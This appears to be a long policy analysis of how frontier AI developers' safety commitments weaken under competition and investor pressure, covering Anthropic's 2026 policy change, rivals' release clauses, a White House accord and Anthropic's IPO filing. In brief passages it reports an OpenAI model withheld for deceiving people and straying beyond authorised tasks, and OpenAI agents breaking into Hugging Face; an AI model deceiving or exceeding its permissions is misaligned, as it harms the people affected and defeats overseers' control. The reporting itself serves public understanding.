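In May 2025 Anthropic alone activated its third level of safeguards, chiefly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. It expected the higher levels to be much harder. It cites a report on model security in which the research institute RAND judged its own top standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" to meet.

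Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it aims to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. TIME reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

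The 2026 commitment is conditional, and it reverses the burden of proof. The 2024 footnote required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless a rival misbehaved, whereas the 2026 policy does not require it to meet the stricter standard until it is satisfied that its rivals meet it.

The announcement gives three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened Anthropic's case when it urged others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company would struggle to meet the higher requirements alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark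 repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Not all of these reasons support the change Anthropic made. When tests are unclear, a company can add the safeguards as a precaution, which Anthropic says it had been doing. One company could not meet RAND's top standard alone, even if it had no competitors. Only the collective action argument explains why the promise should depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed the text in anticipation. That was at least more candid than the alternative it says it rejected, defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy.

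The practical difference is clearest for models that could replace the world's few leading experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophic attack, even by a well-funded team. This would probably require security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more cases, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers. It does expect to meet its recommendation on less advanced weapons.

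Anthropic's recommendations also differ from its own plan for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. In November, an outside group reported that progress had doubled in speed, which suggests that Anthropic was at or near the threshold. Once a developer reaches it, Anthropic recommends that no insider, including the chief executive, should be able to misuse the developer's systems to help cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its development work, run alignment tests and publish a report with outside review.

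The new policy does require more disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months that discloses any gaps between its own measures and its recommendations. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such disclosure can help sustain a shared slowdown. But Anthropic can rewrite these promises too, and it issued four more versions of the policy between April and July.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close outside observers of the company regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some conclude no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. A board member wrote that the new version avoided tying the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A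 unilateral commitment is likewise meant to hold a company to its earlier decision, and it fails if the company can loosen it when temptation approaches.

### Release clauses at other developers

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

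Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The passage does not require the company to announce that it has not adopted a measure.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has a similar effect through a definition. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the danger. If a competitor's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the promise may not apply.

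Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, based its August 2025 Risk Management Framework partly on test scores. One criterion for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. This threshold is so easy to meet that xAI has little need for a clause releasing it from the commitment.

| Developer and date of text | When the promise weakens or does not apply | Check on the company | Who decides |
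|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals do not meet the stricter standard | Published risk reports | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public notice, and safeguards must stay above the rival's | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None in the passage | Google DeepMind |
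| Meta, February 2025 | The same harm is already possible without Meta's model | None in the definition | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model's test scores stay within xAI's limits | Published limits | xAI |

In every case, the company that would benefit from a looser promise also decides whether the condition for loosening it has been met.

One developer's use of its clause could also trigger the others. Suppose that safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, that OpenAI requires an 8, and that a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI's clause would allow it to drop as low as 4 if it judged the added risk to be small. Google DeepMind could then cite two developers that had not adopted its measures, and Anthropic would have less reason to believe that others were meeting its recommendations. The developer with the weakest protections would have set the pace, which Anthropic says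 it fears would happen if one developer paused alone. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this, since they require it to announce that it is lowering its safeguards and to keep them above the rival's.

In its older Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. The 2025 clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI loosen its safety promises if a rival is careless. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the Charter's promise to apply, and it has gone on competing.

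### The record on joint promises

When companies make a promise together, none of them should have to fear being the only one to keep it. That works only if each can tell whether the others are keeping it.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed up later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what all 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and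 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company could score zero because it had neglected security or because it had disclosed nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. The study's scores don't distinguish between the two. Rivals deciding whether to keep their own promises can't tell which is true either, so the low scores matter even if the companies' actual security was better.

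Companies made stricter commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, and others followed. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready by the Paris deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Google published its framework on time but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

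*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without inventing anything new. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no capability at which the company would pause, although the Seoul commitments had been about such limits. The grades measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its document.

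California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic credits its own policy with helping to inspire those rules. California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to follow their frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, so it can legally abandon a promise by rewriting it first.

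### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The 2026 accord began with a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

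On 29 September President Trump signed it with Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Neither company signed, although both had joined the 2023 commitments. No Chinese developer took part.

The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

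1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
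4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". For now, the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public.

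The original text had no timetable either, but one followed within ten weeks. In October the government set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the six companies agreed on dates with the task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

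A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. In *Schellman CEO*, her November article in Fortune, Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the audits and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. Her question is still fair, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has its own reason to be lenient.

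Amodei has written that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he proposed. The steps are only loosely similar, because an auditor who inspected the controls just once a year would seem to satisfy the accord.

Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which helps to explain its content. Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, and Meta, which was trying to catch up, were unlikely to both support a text that limited the pace of AI development. But the accord could produce information. If the auditors' findings reach the other companies or the public, each developer will have a better basis for trusting the others than the 2023 signatories had.

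### A model that OpenAI held back

On the day before the accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals that required it to wait. It gave up a major launch in a market where a better model quickly attracts customers, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

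This is the best evidence that a developer's own standards can override its commercial interest, though OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Duball notes that OpenAI faced a class action over the incident by the end of September. Another model that strayed beyond its instructions could have brought more lawsuits and driven away business customers. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the breach. The company may have become more careful because it had seen the consequences of carelessness.

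OpenAI's delay also lasted only weeks, whereas Anthropic's original promise could have required it to stop training for as long as its safeguards took to build. The case shows that a developer will sometimes unilaterally accept a moderate setback for safety, but it is little evidence of whether one would accept a pause that made it fall behind the leading developers.

### Whether a lone promise only helps careless rivals

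Anthropic defends the February change by arguing that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. The economics of racing gives this some support, since a developer that slows down alone falls behind and removes only part of the danger. Amodei adds that a company can raise standards at other companies by example, and that its example has more influence when it leads. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

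Anthropic's own account of its first policy weakens the defence, because the argument against a lone pause tends to treat rivals' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic made that promise alone, and within a few months it had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Looser promises may spread in the same way. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. OpenAI's release clause appeared six months after Anthropic's footnote and rested on much the same reasoning, although that may be a coincidence.

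The argument also applies to fewer promises than it might seem to. It is strong against a long pause when a careless rival is close behind, but weak against safeguards that cost little, such as the filters Anthropic introduced in 2025, and against a pause shorter than the company's lead. Anthropic seems to accept that it is weak against short pauses, judging by the delay that TIME described.

Any developer can make this argument, because each can find a rival it considers less careful. A company is a poor judge of its own carefulness when its staff and shareholders profit from a favourable verdict. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but outsiders would need evidence beyond its word to conclude that.

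A developer could make the claim checkable by stating in advance what its rivals must do to bring its full promise back into force, and by letting an outsider decide when they have done it. Anthropic favours something like this in principle, since its policy recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Without such a judge, each developer can keep waiting for the others, because it decides for itself whether they have done enough.

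## What investors, lenders and staff with shares stand to lose

A developer that decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough also has shareholders, creditors and staff who may lose money if it stops. The fullest public record of that pressure is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI, which filed for a listing confidentially, has published nothing comparable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its share sale in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies released flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight as their June calls for a slowdown.

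### How capital turns into pressure for speed

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future. For a company whose profits grow steadily, the simplest formula is

V = P / (r − g)

where V is the company's value, P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If r is 10% and g is 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If g falls to 4%, it is worth about 17 times. A third of the value disappears, although profits are still growing.

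Anthropic's investors expect much faster growth than that for some years. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue had grown 47% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this "not good growth" and estimated from prediction markets that the company's expected value fell by about 4% on the news. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old.

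Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its revenue. It has to arrange computing power years before it knows what it will sell, and late orders are expensive. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations led to an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

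Anthropic left the total of its long-term commitments blank in October, so readers added up the contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the total at up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave its own figure of $895.4 billion in an amendment of 2 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

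*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. But about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that a missed obligation could trigger defaults on other agreements, bring forward debt repayments and endanger the company's access to computing.

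By a rough calculation, Anthropic could get through a year without revenue growth, but it would need new funds or cheaper contracts to get through four. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and at the third quarter's pace it would take in $67.8 billion. By the end of 2030 it expects to incur $451.6 billion. If revenue stayed flat until then, it would total about $288 billion, leaving a gap of $163 billion before salaries. Tully puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and Mowshowitz puts them at $131 billion, both less than the gap.

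The pressure is weaker than these totals suggest, for two reasons. First, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If it has kept to that plan, it should be able to pay its bills after a considerable slowdown. Second, most of the computing does not serve customers. By Kahn's count, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on answering customers' requests. The contracts require Anthropic to pay for computers but not to train stronger models on them. A company that slowed its research could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers or for safety work.

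### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving any launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, nobody will dare to order one. Sharma does not model a delay for Anthropic, but the filing contains enough information for a rough estimate.

Ninety days of computing would cost about $17 billion, roughly what the company took in during the third quarter. Existing models would keep earning money in the meantime, so a 90-day delay would not threaten a company with more than $120 billion in hand.

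A delay would cost shareholders more in share value than it would cost the company in cash. Delaying all future profits by t years divides their present value by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. At a 10% rate, a 90-day delay reduces that value by 2.3%. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so the loss would be about $41 billion. Even if the company also wrote off its entire computing bill for those 90 days, the total loss would be under 4% of its value.

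That calculation assumes that profits are delayed, not lost, which is plausible only if rivals wait too. If Anthropic waited alone and permanently lost a tenth of its future profits to competitors, the cost would be $175 billion, about four times as much. Investors therefore have far more reason to fear a delay by their company alone than a shared one, just as developers do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

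A lasting slowdown, however, would lower the growth rate on which the share price depends. Shareholders also have a reason to accept too much risk, because if their company causes a disaster, they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and others bear the rest of the damage. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

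### What Anthropic told its investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus devotes more than 90 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, since most of those pages concern more ordinary matters such as competition and lawsuits. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger that a company disclosed, so risk factors are weak evidence of how worried its leaders are.

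Anthropic was more specific about AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Other passages of the filing fit that reading. Anthropic states that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". It acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In the amendment of 10 November it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

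Twenty days later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would restrict something Anthropic had told investors it needed to compete. The two positions are consistent if the law binds every rival, since none could then win through self-improving AI. But an investor who bought the shares for the growth that such AI might bring would lose from the law, and so has a reason to hope it fails.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, which is consistent with the safety policy it has had since February. This does not rule out short delays. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model while it strengthened its defences against theft. This is probably the delay that Rojas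 put at six weeks or more. The company warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic describes a more expensive choice, its refusal to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection because of the dispute. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, although this principle concerned how a customer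 used existing models. If Anthropic held back a new model, it would lose its position against rivals as well as revenue.

### The November offering

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. By mid-November, Anthropic was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, alongside a separate placement of $26 billion. It ultimately sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called this the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Trading began on 19 November, a day after critics signed a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The shares closed 17% higher, at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

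Buyers invested despite Amodei's essays and the warnings in the prospectus. They may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or thought that Anthropic would do well under one. The technology investor Gavin Baker took the second view in September. He considered Amodei sincere, but said Amodei's proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

The listing also brings the pressure to early backers and employees. It gives them an easier way to sell their stakes, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic first filed. The daily share price now lets them see what a delay or an incident has cost them.

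### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic built its governance to withstand some of this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law lets directors choose safety over profit but seldom requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

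The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of its board. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

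The seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, however many other shares they sell or give away. If a majority of them cannot agree, that share follows the public vote. It lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading |
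| The seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes, including on the other directors | The special share lapses if too few founders remain |
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of ordinary votes | The founders can outvote them |
| Employees, through a special class of share | Vote on certain limited matters | No say on most questions |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one | Their shares gain votes if they sell to an unaffiliated buyer |
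| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Final judgment on risk assessments and release plans | The board and the Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks |

Outside investors therefore cannot vote the founders out for going too slowly. This protects the founders only from shareholders' votes. A cloud company that is owed money can still pressure them, as can an employee who threatens to leave.

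Sharma doubts the arrangement would hold in a dispute. To enforce the Trust's terms in court, an outside shareholder must hold, alone or in a group, at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year and throughout the case. At Anthropic's valuation, few investors could afford that. Sharma also asks who would settle a disagreement between the managers, the board and the Trust over a release, and who would make sure the required approvals came before it.

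Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view, though Fontaine and Stubbs know about national security, which matters for some of the gravest risks. A more serious weakness is that founders and employees with a great deal of money in the company can jointly overrule the trustees, whose independence depends on owning no shares.

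Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Each would still have about $4 billion in shares, and would gain or lose $48 million for every dollar the share price moved. The value of the gifts also depends on the share price, as does the value of Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company's shares. Even someone who cared only about charity would therefore have a reason to want the price to rise.

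### How OpenAI's board lost control in 2023

OpenAI's history shows that legal control can give little real power in a crisis. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. OpenAI had advised them to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". On Friday 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving almost no details.

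Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

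Many of the signers also had money at stake that week. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Money was not the staff's only reason for signing the letter. Toner said in a 2024 interview that some employees expected to earn a lot from the sale, but that others loved their teams or feared for their jobs, and that people had heard the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, voted to remove Altman and signed the letter three days later. In October 2025, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered the removal for at least a year and had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a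 pattern of lying. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also described talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, so a rival had an interest in the outcome too. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

The episode is also an imperfect test of whether financial interests override safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The crisis does show that a board can hold every formal power and still lose within five days if the staff and the main supplier of computing are ready to leave together. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust by voting, they would not have to threaten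 to leave.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned about 26% of the corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A Foundation committee can order the corporation to halt a release.

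On paper, that is a clearer power to stop a model than any in Anthropic's arrangement, where the chief executive and one officer usually make the final decision. But the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. OpenAI's two boards also had almost the same members when the structure took effect, which makes it less likely that one would overrule the other.

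### Markets and lenders

Global markets dipped on the Monday after AI companies called for a slowdown on the weekend of 12 September 2026. Olson attributes the dip to worry about losing one of the year's few reliable sources of growth. A one-day fall is weak evidence of what investors would do if a slowdown became law, since they were also reacting to the news that the developers themselves were frightened.

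Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December, four days after Amodei outlined his proposed pacing law, they were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported. Other news may explain the rise, but the proposal did not worry shareholders enough to prevent it.

Lenders have different interests from shareholders. A bondholder receives fixed interest however fast the borrower grows, so gains little from a race and loses heavily if the borrower fails. A gradual slowdown that left companies able to repay their debts would suit many lenders, but a sudden halt would not, because so much borrowing assumes that demand for computing will keep rising.

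The Bank of England warned about this borrowing in its Financial Stability Report in late November. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' account of the report, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area could more easily spread to others.

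Anthropic and Google, for example, have a circular arrangement. Google owns shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google's stake would lose value just as Anthropic became less able to pay Google. This gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to grow, but Google also develops rival models, so it has a reason to want Anthropic to fall behind.

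Debt on this scale may also make a government hesitate to impose a pause, even if it is convinced of the danger, because it has to consider pension funds and banks. The problem grows with every new contract, which is an argument for agreeing on limits before the companies borrow more, and for introducing those limits slowly and with advance notice.

### Staff with shares

Employees are harder to classify than investors, because they hold shares in the company and also do the work that a slowdown would restrict. Many receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs only if they stay for some years. Faster development raises the value of those shares, and employees who openly criticize the company might lose their jobs and the shares they have not yet earned. Yet more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter asking for tools to pace development.

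The financial sacrifice may be smaller than it looks. On the earlier assumptions, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose about $230,000 from a shared 90-day delay, whereas a catastrophe would make the whole holding worthless. If the employee believed the delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2.4 percentage points, the shares would be worth more with the delay than without it. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. For someone who shares the lower estimate, a delay that removed a quarter of the danger would lower the chance by 2.5 points, enough to make up for the loss. An employee who thinks the danger is negligible would expect to lose the $230,000 and gain nothing in return.

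The pattern of signatures is more consistent with staff acting on their beliefs than on their financial interests. Anthropic's staff were months away from a listing that would let them sell their shares, and they signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. If the prospect of wealth had kept people quiet, few of Anthropic's staff should have signed. But Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, so the comparison cannot show what the same people would have done with less money at stake.

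Signing the letter was also unlikely to reduce the value of anyone's shares by much. In 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter when their pay, their jobs and their loyalty to colleagues all gave them reason to sign. Fewer than 10% of Anthropic's staff signed in 2026, when their concern about safety conflicted with their interest in their shares. The requests were too different for the gap to measure the influence of money. But both letters suggest that owning shares does not stop employees from supporting a slowdown in principle, as long as everyone else slows down too. An employee vote on a delay that applied only to their own company would be a harder test.

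## Who gains from a slowdown and who gains from speed

A delay that covers every developer costs shareholders much less than one their company bears alone, but some companies would still lose more than others. If every developer paused, the leader would keep its lead, a company that had been catching up might lose its chance, and a company that sells chips to both would lose orders. So even if all three wanted a slowdown, they would want different terms.

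### Delay in building and delay in regulating

In this debate, "delay" can mean holding back new AI models or holding back regulation while models can go on improving. A company can want one and oppose the other. Anthropic asks for slower development and faster legislation. Nvidia gains from the opposite because it sells more chips when developers race and fewer when a law limits what they may train. A developer that is behind may want both delays, because it gains ground while the leaders wait and keeps it if the law takes years to reach companies of its size.

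In 2025 some American politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI, which would have delayed the rules but not AI development. Amodei, who fought the attempt publicly, objects that it offered no federal law in return, and Mowshowitz calls blocking state regulation without one absurd.

The date a rule takes effect can matter as much as its content. A cap on new models does little harm to a developer that has already trained its strongest one. A company can therefore sincerely support a limit and still hope it takes effect later.

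### What the leaders would gain

Leading developers could gain from a shared slowdown because they would keep their lead, spend less on training and go on earning from the models they already sell. The South Korean news site inews24 (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal analysis, adds that the savings and continued income matter most to a company about to sell shares.

Anthropic's accounts support part of this. If a slowdown had let the company halve its $5.0 billion spending on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 without losing revenue, its operating loss would have become a profit of about $1.9 billion. It could not save much more, because it cannot cancel most of its long-term contracts. Its revenue would also hold up only if rivals slowed too, because customers would switch if a competitor offered a better model.

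OpenAI may also have had more than one reason to put off its share sale until 2027. It says it did so because of safety, but inews24 cites a New York Times report that in June OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

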